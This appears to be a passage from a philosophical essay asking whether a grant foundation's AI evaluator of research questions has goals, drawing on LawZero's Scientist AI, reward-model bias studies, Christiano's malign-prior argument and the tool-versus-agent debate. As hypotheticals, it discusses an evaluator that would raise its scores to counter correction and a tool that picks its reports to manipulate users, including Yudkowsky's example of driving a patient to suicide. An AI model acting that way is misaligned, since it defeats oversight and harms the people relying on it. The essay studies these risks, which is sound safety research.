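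If the foundation asks an evaluator how likely it is that the filter study would be good, the right answer after the colleague's news is 0.75. On Lewis's and Broome's accounts, nobody has to want the study any more than before. An evaluator could also calculate the 0.6, but Broome's thesis is about people who have desires, and doesn't imply that anything able to calculate expected goodness has desires.

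The discussion so far treats desires as states that move people to act. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, contrast this with the view that desires are positive evaluations. On that view, an evaluator that sincerely rated a study as good would come closer to wanting it. But it could give the same rating whatever the consequences of doing so, and then it wouldn't be goal-directed in the sense that worries the foundation.

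### Judging without caring

Even if judging and wanting are different states, judging might always bring some wanting with it. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it (Bromwich 2013). Motivational externalists think the judgment motivates only people who also have a suitable desire (Finlay 2012, *Metaethics*). Lewis's proof doesn't settle this dispute, because internalists need to claim only that the judgment brings some motivation, not that the motivation's strength equals the strength of a belief.

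The usual test case is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them. Externalists think such a person could exist. The entry also points out that other judgments about what is good or worth doing typically motivate people too, so we can ask whether someone could judge a research question significant and be indifferent to it. A burnt-out referee, for example, might rank grant proposals very accurately without caring whether anyone carries them out.

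An externalist can take the referee at his word and say that he knows which proposals matter but has no desire that would turn this knowledge into motivation. An internalist has several replies. Smith allows that people can fail to be moved by their own judgments if they are practically irrational, for example because of depression or apathy, and burnout may count. The referee might also have a cold desire, which he would show by pressing a button if that were all it took to fund the best proposal. Or he might not be judging significance at all. In the 1950s R. M. Hare suggested that people sometimes use "good" as if it were in inverted commas, to mean "what others call good". The referee may only be reporting what his colleagues would call significant.

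This last reply matters most for evaluators. "Physicists would call this question significant" is a claim about physicists, though in a grant meeting it can sound interchangeable with "this question is significant." A visitor can know which foods a religion forbids and feel no reluctance to eat them. Internalism concerns the judgments people make by their own standards, so even an internalist has no reason to think that reporting someone else's standards motivates the person reporting them. A physicist's ambitious student might act on such a report, but only because he wants to impress the physicist.

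Scientific Judge makes the second kind of judgment, as far as its training goes, because it learned to predict what other researchers cite. Changing its prompt to "which paper is more significant?" would make the answer sound like a first-person judgment, but wouldn't show that the model had acquired standards of its own. To attribute a goal to the Judge, an internalist would first have to show that it judges significance for itself, while an externalist would have to find a desire separate from the judgment.

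### Questions nobody has considered

The foundation's generator may write a question that no physicist has considered. "Physicists call this significant" is false of every such question, good or bad, so the evaluator cannot report existing judgments and has to estimate what physicists *would* say if they thought about it.

Philosophers have proposed similar accounts of value itself. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, discusses theories that connect believing something right with the favourable attitude people would take toward it under certain conditions. Such a theory can assign a value to questions nobody has asked, but someone has to specify the conditions. Physicists might react one way after reading a title and another way after a week with the calculations. They might split evenly, or react differently depending on who presents the question. The foundation would have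 to decide which of these reactions counts, and it can't determine that from the citation record.

Developers can check the evaluator's verdict on two old papers against citation counts, but for a new question they have to ask people or wait. Until then, the evaluator must base its verdict on physicists' reasons, such as whether an answer would bear on a theory they care about or let them build an instrument they lack. To an observer, this looks very much like judging significance for oneself, and the evaluator's written reasoning might be identical whether it was applying physicists' reasons or its own.

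Even so, reasoning from a standard doesn't require endorsing it. A lawyer predicts how a court will rule by working through the arguments as the judge would, including arguments she thinks are bad, and she may hope to lose. On new questions, though, the foundation loses an easy way to check that the evaluator is still following physicists' standards. If the evaluator drifted toward some other standard, its scores would be wrong, and the foundation couldn't detect the error from any existing record.

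### A fact about attitudes

Ordinary text mixes facts with opinions, and researchers at LawZero have proposed a way to separate them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train a model to estimate how probable statements are, using only data that a program has sorted into facts and communication acts. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, which states that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The model treats the claim itself as a hypothesis, and should give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. Bengio and colleagues call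 this sorting contextualization, and set out what it must achieve but have not yet given a complete algorithm for it.

"Red is the best color" needs more care because it is phrased as a fact about red but expresses a preference. Bengio and colleagues translate it in two ways, either as a record that Yoshua Bengio said those words or as a record that he prefers red. He might say the words without preferring red, to be kind to someone with a new red car. They record "Torture is wrong" as something a person said, because philosophers who disagree about whether moral claims can be true still agree about whether someone made one. They don't promise that their model would converge on the moral truth, if there is one.

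A reviewer's remark that the filter question is significant could go into the data in the same way. The model would learn that she said it, and might infer that she would value an answer. The design also requires the model to consider whether each asserted claim is true, but the data may not determine what would make "the filter question is significant" true. When the evidence leaves a statement's meaning unclear, Bengio and colleagues want the model to express uncertainty or abstain, which would not help a foundation choose ten grants.

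Naming a group and a date fixes most of this problem. The claim "On 1 October 2026, most of the board would rank the filter question above the bacteria question" is true or false once someone specifies the conditions under which the board would do the ranking. The board's attitude also helps explain what its members say and how they vote, so a model has evidence about it. In this sense, significance is a fact about people's attitudes, and the evaluator can estimate those attitudes without sharing them.

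LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* similarly says that the planned model could predict whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about the principle. A footnote says that a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs, which is close to what the consequence test measures. Such a model would resemble the amoralist, but it would be possible even if externalism were wrong, because its estimates concern what people value.

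Existing evaluators don't have this protection. The Judge's starting model learned from ordinary text, in which people say what matters to them and campaign to get it funded. Bengio and colleagues think that training a model to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives too. The later training on citation counts rewarded the Judge for accurate reports, but it may not have removed everything the model had already picked up.

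### When a standard becomes an objective

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, an essay in *Daedalus*, Krenn and Champion (2026) want machines to have something closer to the attitude itself. They believe artificial scientists will need versions of the traits that make human scientists successful, and propose turning curiosity, surprise and interest into "computable, nonanthropocentric objectives". By "nonanthropocentric" they mean the definitions should apply to both human and artificial scientists, so a definition of interest could still refer to what people care about, as Kitcher's account of significance requires.

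For SciMuse, one of their projects, more than a hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society helped rate how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. The project now has over four thousand rated ideas, but Krenn and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. A model trained on these ratings would be an evaluator in the same sense as the Judge, with group leaders' opinions in place of citations. However, Krenn and Champion also ask how to build machines that are "intrinsically interested in exploring the universe", and a machine that predicts which ideas interest other people doesn't meet that description.

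IBM's Chef Watson, another of their examples, shows how a score can become an objective. Its developers scored each new recipe for novelty, based on how much it would change the overall distribution of known recipes, and for pleasantness, using data on how people rate flavours. At that point the scores were only a standard, which a cook could have used to decide whether to try someone else's recipe. The developers then had the program search for recipes that maximised a combination of the two scores. This made the combination the objective of the search, though the formula for scoring each recipe could stay the same.

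In the same way, the foundation turns its evaluator's scores into an objective when it funds the highest-scoring questions. That objective belongs to the selector, or to the foundation that set it up. Krenn and Champion also leave some of these choices to people, whom they expect to remain in charge of the broad directions of research and of allocating resources. They also ask how to guard against Goodhart's law, which in their case means policies for doing science that exploit the measure used to judge them.

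In artificial curiosity, a reward shapes the behaviour of the program that receives it. In games like Super Mario, a player must take many actions before it becomes clear whether any of them helped, so researchers reward a program for taking actions whose consequences it can't yet predict. Programs trained this way can play many games without using the games' own scores. They learn to act in whatever way brings more of the reward, so curiosity is an objective of their own behaviour. An evaluator can predict what physicists value without making significant research its own objective.

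## Do inductive biases give the evaluator goals?

Nobody has yet judged the foundation's new questions, so an evaluator has to go beyond the records it learned from. How it does so depends partly on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. This suggests an argument that every learned evaluator has goals:

1. The training data fit many generalizations, which disagree about new questions.
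2. Something other than the data must therefore break the tie.
3. Whatever breaks the tie favours some questions over others.
4. So the evaluator has preferences of its own about which questions people study.

Premise 1 is easy to accept. Suppose every health question the board valued in the past concerned a common disease and was also cheap to study. "Common diseases matter" and "cheap studies matter" fit the board's records equally well, but they imply different answers about a cheap study of a rare disease, and the records can't show which answer is right. In a related phenomenon, which machine-learning researchers call model multiplicity, models can perform about equally well on a benchmark and still behave differently on individual cases (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*).

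Simplicity is the natural candidate for breaking ties. Solomonoff prediction, an idealized method of learning from data, makes simplicity precise by giving hypotheses a higher initial probability if shorter computer programs can express them. But Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Predictors that start from different machines converge as data accumulate, but a foundation with a few hundred past votes can't rely on that convergence.

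Premise 3 follows almost automatically, because two generalizations that disagree must score at least one question differently. An evaluator that favoured no question over any other would be useless to the foundation. Even Fornasiere and colleagues, who want to build an AI system without preferences, consider it right that people's interests shape which questions scientists study.

The argument goes wrong at the last step, where "favour" changes its meaning. In premise 3, favouring a question means giving it a higher score, while the conclusion is about wanting people to study it. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy favours high numbers only in the first sense, and its error would be the same whatever depended on the reading. The conclusion requires the further premise that the tie-breaker favours generalizations that make the scores depend on their own effects. People have described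 several ways for values to enter through a learner's design or its inductive bias, and only one of them would supply this premise.

### Values in the design

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

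Suppose the foundation wants a yes or no on each question and thinks that missing a significant question is twice as bad as funding an insignificant one. If a question has probability *p* of being significant, a "no" has an expected loss of 2*p* and a "yes" has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The foundation should therefore say yes whenever *p* is above 1/3. A question with a probability of 0.4 gets a yes, although it is probably insignificant.

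The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report the probability and let other people weigh the consequences of error. In the foundation's case, the evaluator would report 0.4 and the selector would apply the cutoff of 1/3. Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that this division of labour can't keep values out of machine learning, because designers also make value-laden choices inside the program. Her main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Scientific Judge involves such choices too. Most of its pairs come from physics, so its total reward in training depends far more on how well it predicts physicists' citations than biologists'.

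Fornasiere and colleagues go further when they say that a classifier with double the weight on one class has a preference. We can check this by working out what the doubling does. Suppose 40% of questions like the water-filter one turn out to be significant. Training penalises a score *q* by −ln *q* if the question turns out significant and by −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. If the designer doubles the penalty for significant questions, the average penalty is

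−2(0.4) ln *q* − 0.6 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when 0.8/*q* = 0.6/(1 − *q*), which gives

*q* = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57

Without the doubling, the best score would be 0.4. For any probability *p*, the doubled weight makes the best score 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is above 0.5 whenever *p* is above 1/3. This is the same cutoff as before, so the designer has only moved the penalty for missing a question from the selector's rule into the training.

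With an even tilt, a more probable question still gets a higher score, so a selector that takes the top ten would choose the same ten. Anyone who knows about the doubling can also recover the original probability, since 0.57/(2 − 0.57) is 0.4. The ranking changes only if the tilt is uneven. If the designer doubled the weight for cancer questions alone, a cancer question with a probability of 0.4 would score 0.57 and rank above a filter question with a probability of 0.5.

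Even then, the score doesn't depend on its effects. Like the evaluator trained on the director's tilted labels, this one would give the cancer question the same score no matter who got the money.

For Fornasiere and colleagues, a goal-directed agent "breaks an a priori symmetry" between outcomes in its environment. The doubled weight breaks a symmetry because it makes two kinds of error count differently without any basis in the observations, but these are errors about a record rather than outcomes in the environment. The designer does prefer one outcome to another, and presumably chose the number 2 because of the consequences of missing a question.

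The designer's reasons also affect whether the doubling satisfies LawZero's requirement of consequence invariance. Fornasiere and colleagues want the trained model to be the same whatever utility function someone assigns to the effects of its predictions. On a strict reading, the model fails this requirement if the designer would have chosen a different weight had missing a question been less harmful, even though the model never received feedback about effects. The classifier would be identical if the designer had picked the number 2 at random.

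### Values from pretraining

An evaluator can have a bias that nobody chose, because developers usually build it from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Christian and colleagues studied this in reward models, which evaluate responses rather than research. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones, and developers use the scores to train chatbots.

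Christian and colleagues asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Some of the ten were based on Google's Gemma language models and the others on Meta's Llama models. An earlier study had found that one Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

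To test whether this pattern was general, they used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. They also used a list of words that experts had sorted into agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "love" and "friends". When the question asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when it asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standards. On average, the top ten tokens for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

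Those ten models also differed in how developers had trained them, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, and gave both the same preference data and training settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and never closed.

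They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data helped, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama. Even that wasn't enough to mitigate the difference between either of them and models built on Qwen, a third family. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its biases.

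This is good evidence that premises 1 to 3 hold in practice, at least for reward models. Two models with the same training data can favour different things because of what they learned beforehand. The evidence about research evaluators is less direct, since the experiment used one-word answers and fairly small models. The Judge, which started from a Qwen model, had far more than 100,000 training pairs, but the 100,000 figure comes from one pair of model families and two kinds of words, so we can't infer from it how much of Qwen's bias remains in the Judge.

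Do these inherited values amount to goals? Christian and colleagues use a piece of mathematics that might suggest so. When developers train a language model to earn reward without straying too far from its starting point, the ideal result makes each response more or less likely according to its reward. The formula also works in reverse. For almost any two language models, we can calculate a reward that would turn the first into the second. Apart from a scaling factor and a constant, the reward for a word *y* is

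*r*(*y*) = ln *p*₂(*y*) − ln *p*₁(*y*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the two models give it. If the first model says "Freedom" 10% of the time and the second says it 40% of the time, the reward for that word is ln 4, or about 1.4. Christian and colleagues gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to say, and calculated the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Freedom" came out at the top and "Love" second from the bottom, just above a formatting symbol.

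The calculation describes compactly how the two models differ and helps trace the reward models' biases to their origins. But nobody trained Gemma into Llama with this reward, and the formula would also produce a reward for two models that differed only in their spelling. We can describe any difference in bias as a difference in reward, so doing so is no evidence that either model is trying to bring about an outcome. The experiments don't test whether either model is doing that, because they never varied what would follow from a high score for "Love".

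Training on 77,000 preference pairs did not remove the preference for communion. This lends some support to the worry that human drives picked up in pretraining could survive the Judge's later training, but someone would still have to show that pretraining instilled such drives.

### Agents inside the prior

In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how the tie-breaker itself could bring in goals. His argument concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which sets the initial probabilities in Solomonoff prediction. As Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, this prior includes all the Turing machines (simple idealized computers) that output strings of symbols when run without input, and weights each one by the length of its description. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a machine whose description is ten bits shorter than another's starts out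 1,024 times as probable.

Some short programs simulate whole universes, and civilizations might evolve in some of them. Suppose such a civilization works out that someone elsewhere is using Solomonoff prediction to make an important decision. It could choose a place in its universe from which a short program might read a string, and write a copy there of the data the predictor has seen so far. A program that simulates this universe and reads from that place then fits the data as well as the true explanation does. If that program is also shorter, it gets more weight, and the civilization can continue the string in whatever way would lead to the decision it wants.

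For the foundation, the data might be the board's past votes, and the next symbol might be a verdict on the water-filter question. That verdict would appear because of the effects it would have, which the original argument failed to establish. In this case, the tie-breaker would favour a generalization that contains a goal.

A short program can produce a complicated universe, just as a few rules can produce a vast number of chess games, so a program containing an entire civilization could be shorter than the true explanation. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a later restatement, Christiano adds that the true explanation has to describe our universe and also single out the data, such as the recordings of one particular camera on Earth. A civilization could write its string somewhere much easier to single out, such as in the highest-energy events in its universe.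 Even if the civilization had only a 1% chance of attempting this, the program would be penalized by only about 7 bits.

A critic in the same discussion objects that the civilization can't know which events in its universe affect the program's output. In the critic's example, the program has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, which makes 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The civilization can't reduce this uncertainty, however intelligent it is, because nothing it can observe depends on the settings. Christiano replies that most settings produce garbage, which the civilization can ignore, and that it can write to many places at once. He adds that very few settings would happen to read from a particular camera, so the true explanation has the same problem. They disagree about which of two tiny probabilities is larger.

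Another defence of the prior uses a mathematical guarantee. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* considers a version of Solomonoff prediction limited to programs below a certain length and running time. If one of those programs predicts well and is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's total error will exceed that program's by at most about 1,000 bits, however many predictions it makes. On this argument, a civilization can't mislead the predictor for long. Another commenter answers that a program with goals could also predict accurately on average and save its errors for the moments that matter. If the good program gave the true answer a probability close to one and the predictor gave it one in a thousand, the error would add about 10 bits to the total. The guarantee therefore allows about a hundred such errors, and a program with goals might need only one.

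Cole Wyeth, who wrote the post they were discussing, now takes the argument more seriously than he once did, though he still has many reservations. Solomonoff prediction ignores the fact that anything predicting our universe must itself run on a computer inside it, and he thinks an attacker might be able to exploit this mistake. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the conclusion depends little on the details of Solomonoff prediction and that a more general argument could do without them.

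The Judge is very different from the predictor in this argument. No computer can run full Solomonoff prediction, and training a neural network doesn't involve weighing every possible program. The argument shows that a preference for simplicity isn't automatically harmless, but it gives us little reason to think the Judge's verdicts come from an agent acting strategically.

The argument is more relevant to LawZero's design, because Bengio and colleagues want their model to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on data. They suggest a prior that favours short descriptions of how the world works. They reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent, as a historian can conclude that a forger wrote a letter without becoming a forger. Updating gives more weight to hypotheses that explain the data, but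 it doesn't give the posterior an objective about its own outputs.

They add that if a malicious-agent hypothesis came to dominate the posterior, people could detect it by querying the model for explanations of the data. A model that assigned high probability to such an agent would also predict that it would do harm, which would make their system more likely to withhold its answers.

This reply establishes that the posterior has no goals of its own, but Christiano's argument doesn't require it to have any. If the historian thinks a forger wrote the whole archive and has to predict the next letter, she will predict whatever the forger would write. Suppose the posterior gives 90% of its weight to a hypothesis on which a strategist controls the data and the filter question has a 0.1 chance of winning the board's vote. The other 10% goes to the true explanation, which puts the chance at 0.9.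 The prediction is then

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The model has followed the rules of probability and reported its answer honestly, but the strategist has still caused the filter question to get a low score. Expecting harm would make the system cautious about a dangerous chemical, but might not make it cautious about a water filter, because a low score doesn't look like harm.

The answer therefore depends largely on whether the prior gives such hypotheses any real weight. Bengio and colleagues assume that mechanisms capable of supporting a difficult harmful plan take up only a small part of a broad prior. Christiano's argument counts against this assumption for priors that favour short programs, because a short program can produce a civilization without describing it. LawZero's hypotheses describe causes in the world rather than simply outputting the data, which may make the attack harder.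 Bengio and colleagues treat a malicious process hidden in the network's weights as a departure from the posterior, and argue separately that dangerous departures are rare.

### When a bias does the same harm

A biased evaluator can do as much damage as one with a goal. If an evaluator overrates cancer questions and the foundation funds the ten highest scores, the villagers lose their water filter whether or not the evaluator wanted that result. But the two kinds of evaluator respond differently to correction. Suppose the foundation discovers that the evaluator gives a cancer question 0.57 when it should get 0.4, and starts correcting the scores. This fixes the problem if the evaluator is only biased. If it were trying to get cancer research funded and learned of the correction, it would raise its scores to compensate.

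But the foundation has to find the bias before it can correct it, and one evaluator's rankings won't reveal it. The foundation could use the method of Christian and colleagues and train a second evaluator on the same votes but from a different language model. Any large, systematic disagreement between the two would suggest that at least one evaluator's rankings reflected values that didn't come from the board. Agreement would be less informative, because both language models might have learned the same bias from similar text.

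Bias also becomes more harmful when many institutions share it. Ten foundations with human panels will make different mistakes, so if one panel overlooks a good question, another may still accept it. If all ten use evaluators built on the same language model, they may all reject the same questions, as though someone had coordinated their decisions. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that opaque AI systems can entrench existing biases while appearing statistically objective, and agreement among ten foundations would add to that appearance.

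Someone could also choose a bias for its effects. A company that sells evaluators might try several language models and pick the one that gives the highest scores to research on its own products. The evaluator would pass the consequence test, even though the company had selected its scores for their effects. The foundation could uncover this goal only by investigating how the company chose the model. Bengio and colleagues exclude a similar case from the scope of their safety argument, in which someone engineers the prior to steer people toward harmful outcomes.

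## Does searching over candidate questions turn scoring into pursuit?

The foundation's generator, evaluator and selector together behave much like something that is looking for significant questions. If we add more candidates, they tend to find a better one, and if we delete their first choice, they select the next best. So even if the evaluator has no goals by itself, perhaps it gains one when it is part of a search.

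### Displaying and executing

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI, had assumed without argument that an advanced AI would be an agent. The part of his critique reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives Google Maps as an example of an alternative. Google Maps searches many routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and traffic, and shows the user the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and try again, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

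Karnofsky called such a program a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some parameter *P*, given the available data. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually leave out the step that carries out the action. On this account, searching doesn't make a program an agent, however many options it considers, because tools search too. An evaluator that ranks four hundred questions for a programme officer would be a tool, but a system that automatically paid out the foundation's money based on the same ranking would be an agent.

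Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that both steps are harder than they sound. Karnofsky had sketched a program that loops through every possible action, predicts the outcome, and reports the action with the most useful one. No real program can do this for a hard problem, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A real program has to use shortcuts to choose which options to check, so its answer depends on the shortcuts as well as on *P*. For the foundation, the generator is one of these shortcuts. If it tends to produce cancer questions, they will fill the list, and the evaluator will never score the questions the generator leaves out.

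Yudkowsky is also concerned about how a program reports its results. The chess computer Deep Blue might recommend a pawn move because of a calculation covering billions of sequences of moves. Nobody could read all of that, so a helpful program would have to choose what to tell the user. If it chooses by predicting how the user will react, the report becomes an action. In an example Yudkowsky adapts from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will soon die whatever anyone does. It picks that reply because the patient will then despair and commit suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

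A commenter on Karnofsky's critique identified the ambiguity that makes this possible. A program could predict what would happen if people carried out an action, or what would happen if the program *output* that action. For the water-filter question, the evaluator could predict how much the answer would matter if someone found it, or what would happen if the evaluator gave the question a 9. An evaluator that chose its scores by the second kind of prediction would be a pursuer, because different effects would lead to different scores. An evaluator that used only the first kind would not be a pursuer, whether it searched through four hundred questions or four million.

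Karnofsky's distinction between displaying and executing doesn't determine which kind of prediction a program makes. A program that only displays text can still choose the text for its effects, and one that moves money can rely on honest estimates.

### The pressure to let tools act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that even if tool AIs are possible, people won't stick with them, partly because human review is slow. If a person's checks take up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. Once the foundation's generator produces questions in bulk, a programme officer who reads them all will be the slowest step, and the foundation will be tempted to replace her with a line of code.

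Branwen describes this happening in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, people left most of the play to the programs and chose among their suggestions. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from mistakes by the human partner, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

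Branwen's other reason is that programs learn better when they can choose their own data. Suppose the evaluator has a ranked list of four hundred questions and has to place a new one by asking the board to compare questions. Comparing the new question with every question on the list would take four hundred votes. If the evaluator starts in the middle of the list and uses each answer to choose the next comparison, it needs at most nine, provided the board is consistent. But choosing comparisons is a kind of action, because it uses the board's time and affects what the board thinks about.

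Karnofsky anticipated this kind of objection and replied that a tool can treat its data as fixed and, if more data would help, display a suggestion that people collect it. He would also let people skip some of these checks once experience showed they were unnecessary. That would work for the foundation, but every check slows the evaluator down, which brings back the problem of speed.

Branwen also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes acting will help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Even with that assumption, it shows only which systems people will have reasons to build. The word "want" in Branwen's title is a figure of speech for the pressure on developers and their customers to choose agents over tools.

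An evaluator can also have some kinds of agency without having the goal that worries the foundation. One that picks its own comparisons to rank questions accurately is pursuing a goal, since it would pick different comparisons if those became more informative. But the goal of accuracy doesn't give it a preference about who gets the grant.

### A classifier that plays chess

Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed but not an ordinary classifier. A critic of the Scientist AI proposal objected that it would be easy to train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. If someone then plays whichever move the classifier rates highest, the result is a chess player, and the only change is that people now call its outputs moves. If this is right, an evaluator and an agent may differ in little more than name.

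Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google had already built almost exactly such a system in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15.3 billion estimates. They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and trained a neural network to predict which bin each estimate fell into. Like the Judge, the network learned to match a record that was already complete.

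A short program plays chess by using the network to score each legal move and picking the one with the highest expected chance of winning. It compares only these scores, whereas Stockfish evaluates moves by searching through sequences of future moves. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain this result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

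The network also reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a player with a 100-point advantage should win about 64% of the points. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and that its occasional tactical mistakes may do more damage against programs. They also suggest that the two ratings may not be comparable, because people and programs rarely play each other.

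*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* adds that the 2895 rating comes from about 150 games, all against people who had chosen to challenge a bot, and that a Lichess rating of 2900 might only barely correspond to grandmaster strength. Its author later reported that Ruoss and colleagues had unpublished results supporting their claim. The critic's objection requires only that the classifier play well, so the exact rating matters little.

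Later networks play even better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters that ranks the possible moves and estimates who will win. Its rating was 2374 when it played its top-ranked move, and 2466 when a program used it to evaluate the position after each legal move and chose the move that led to the best one. The network of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2299 on the same scale. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines another network that plays at grandmaster level from its ranking of moves alone.

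In one respect, the critic's case is stronger than the example suggests. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to name Stockfish's top-ranked move directly, without estimating the chances of winning. These networks output moves, but each is still a classifier trained to match a fixed record. They solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for equally small networks that estimated the chances of winning, a gap Ruoss and colleagues attribute largely to having fewer training examples. Nothing suggests that naming moves gave these networks a goal of winning that the other networks lacked.

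### What the search adds

We can see what search contributes by keeping the network fixed and changing how a program uses it. Ruoss and colleagues did this with DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. The table gives the ratings from their tournament. The last column shows the ratings when the program used the network to guide 400 simulations of possible continuations before each move.

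| Network | Top-ranked move | Move with the best estimated result | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

For Leela, searching added 440 Elo points to the best result without search, enough to score about 93% against an opponent at the lower rating. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, but these come from a separate rating list and aren't comparable with the figures above.

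All of that extra strength came from outside the network, which evaluates a position the same way whether or not a search is using it. The critic is right that a few lines of code can turn a scorer into a formidable player. But the aim of winning belongs to the network and that code together, and the selection rule determines whether the program plays to win or to lose. If it picked the move with the *lowest* score, the same network would help it lose, though the network's estimate for each move would not change.

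The first system's play in winning positions also suggests that the network had no aim of its own. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded a 100% chance of winning, regardless of the checkmate's length. Several moves could therefore share the top score, and the program would choose among them more or less at random. In one game it chose a five-move checkmate when it could have forced one in three. Because it had no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch from one winning plan to another, and it sometimes drew or even lost games despite an overwhelming advantage.

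Ruoss and colleagues fixed this outside the network by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five scored above 99%. They also added a rule about draws, because a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times and the network wasn't given earlier positions. We would expect these failures if the network had only learned to match Stockfish's percentages. Where the percentages didn't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, nothing else in the system steered play towards finishing the game.

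A network could also do some searching internally. Monroe and colleagues mention earlier work that found evidence of learned planning in one of Leela's networks, so a scorer may look ahead even when no separate program does the searching. The Judge might likewise model how other researchers would build on a paper before it predicts the citations. But looking ahead can just be a way to make an estimate more accurate. A network can work through the next few moves to evaluate a position without having a preference about whether anyone plays them.

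### Moves and questions

The comparison with chess is misleading in one way, because Ruoss and colleagues' network estimates the outcome of each possible move, so picking the move with the highest estimate steers the game toward a win. If the opponent blocks a threat, the estimates change and so does the choice of move. The system as a whole therefore responds to changes in the consequences of its moves, at least under the normal rules of chess. If someone announced that the checkmated player would now be the winner, it would play as before.

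The foundation's evaluator estimates how much the board would value a question, not what a grant would achieve. Suppose another charity has already paid for the water-filter study. The question is just as significant, so the evaluator still scores it highly, and an automatic selector wastes a grant on it. A system that pursued significant results would take into account that the grant made no difference and fund something else. Combining an evaluator of significance with a rule that picks the highest score therefore produces a system that is rather poor at pursuing significant results.

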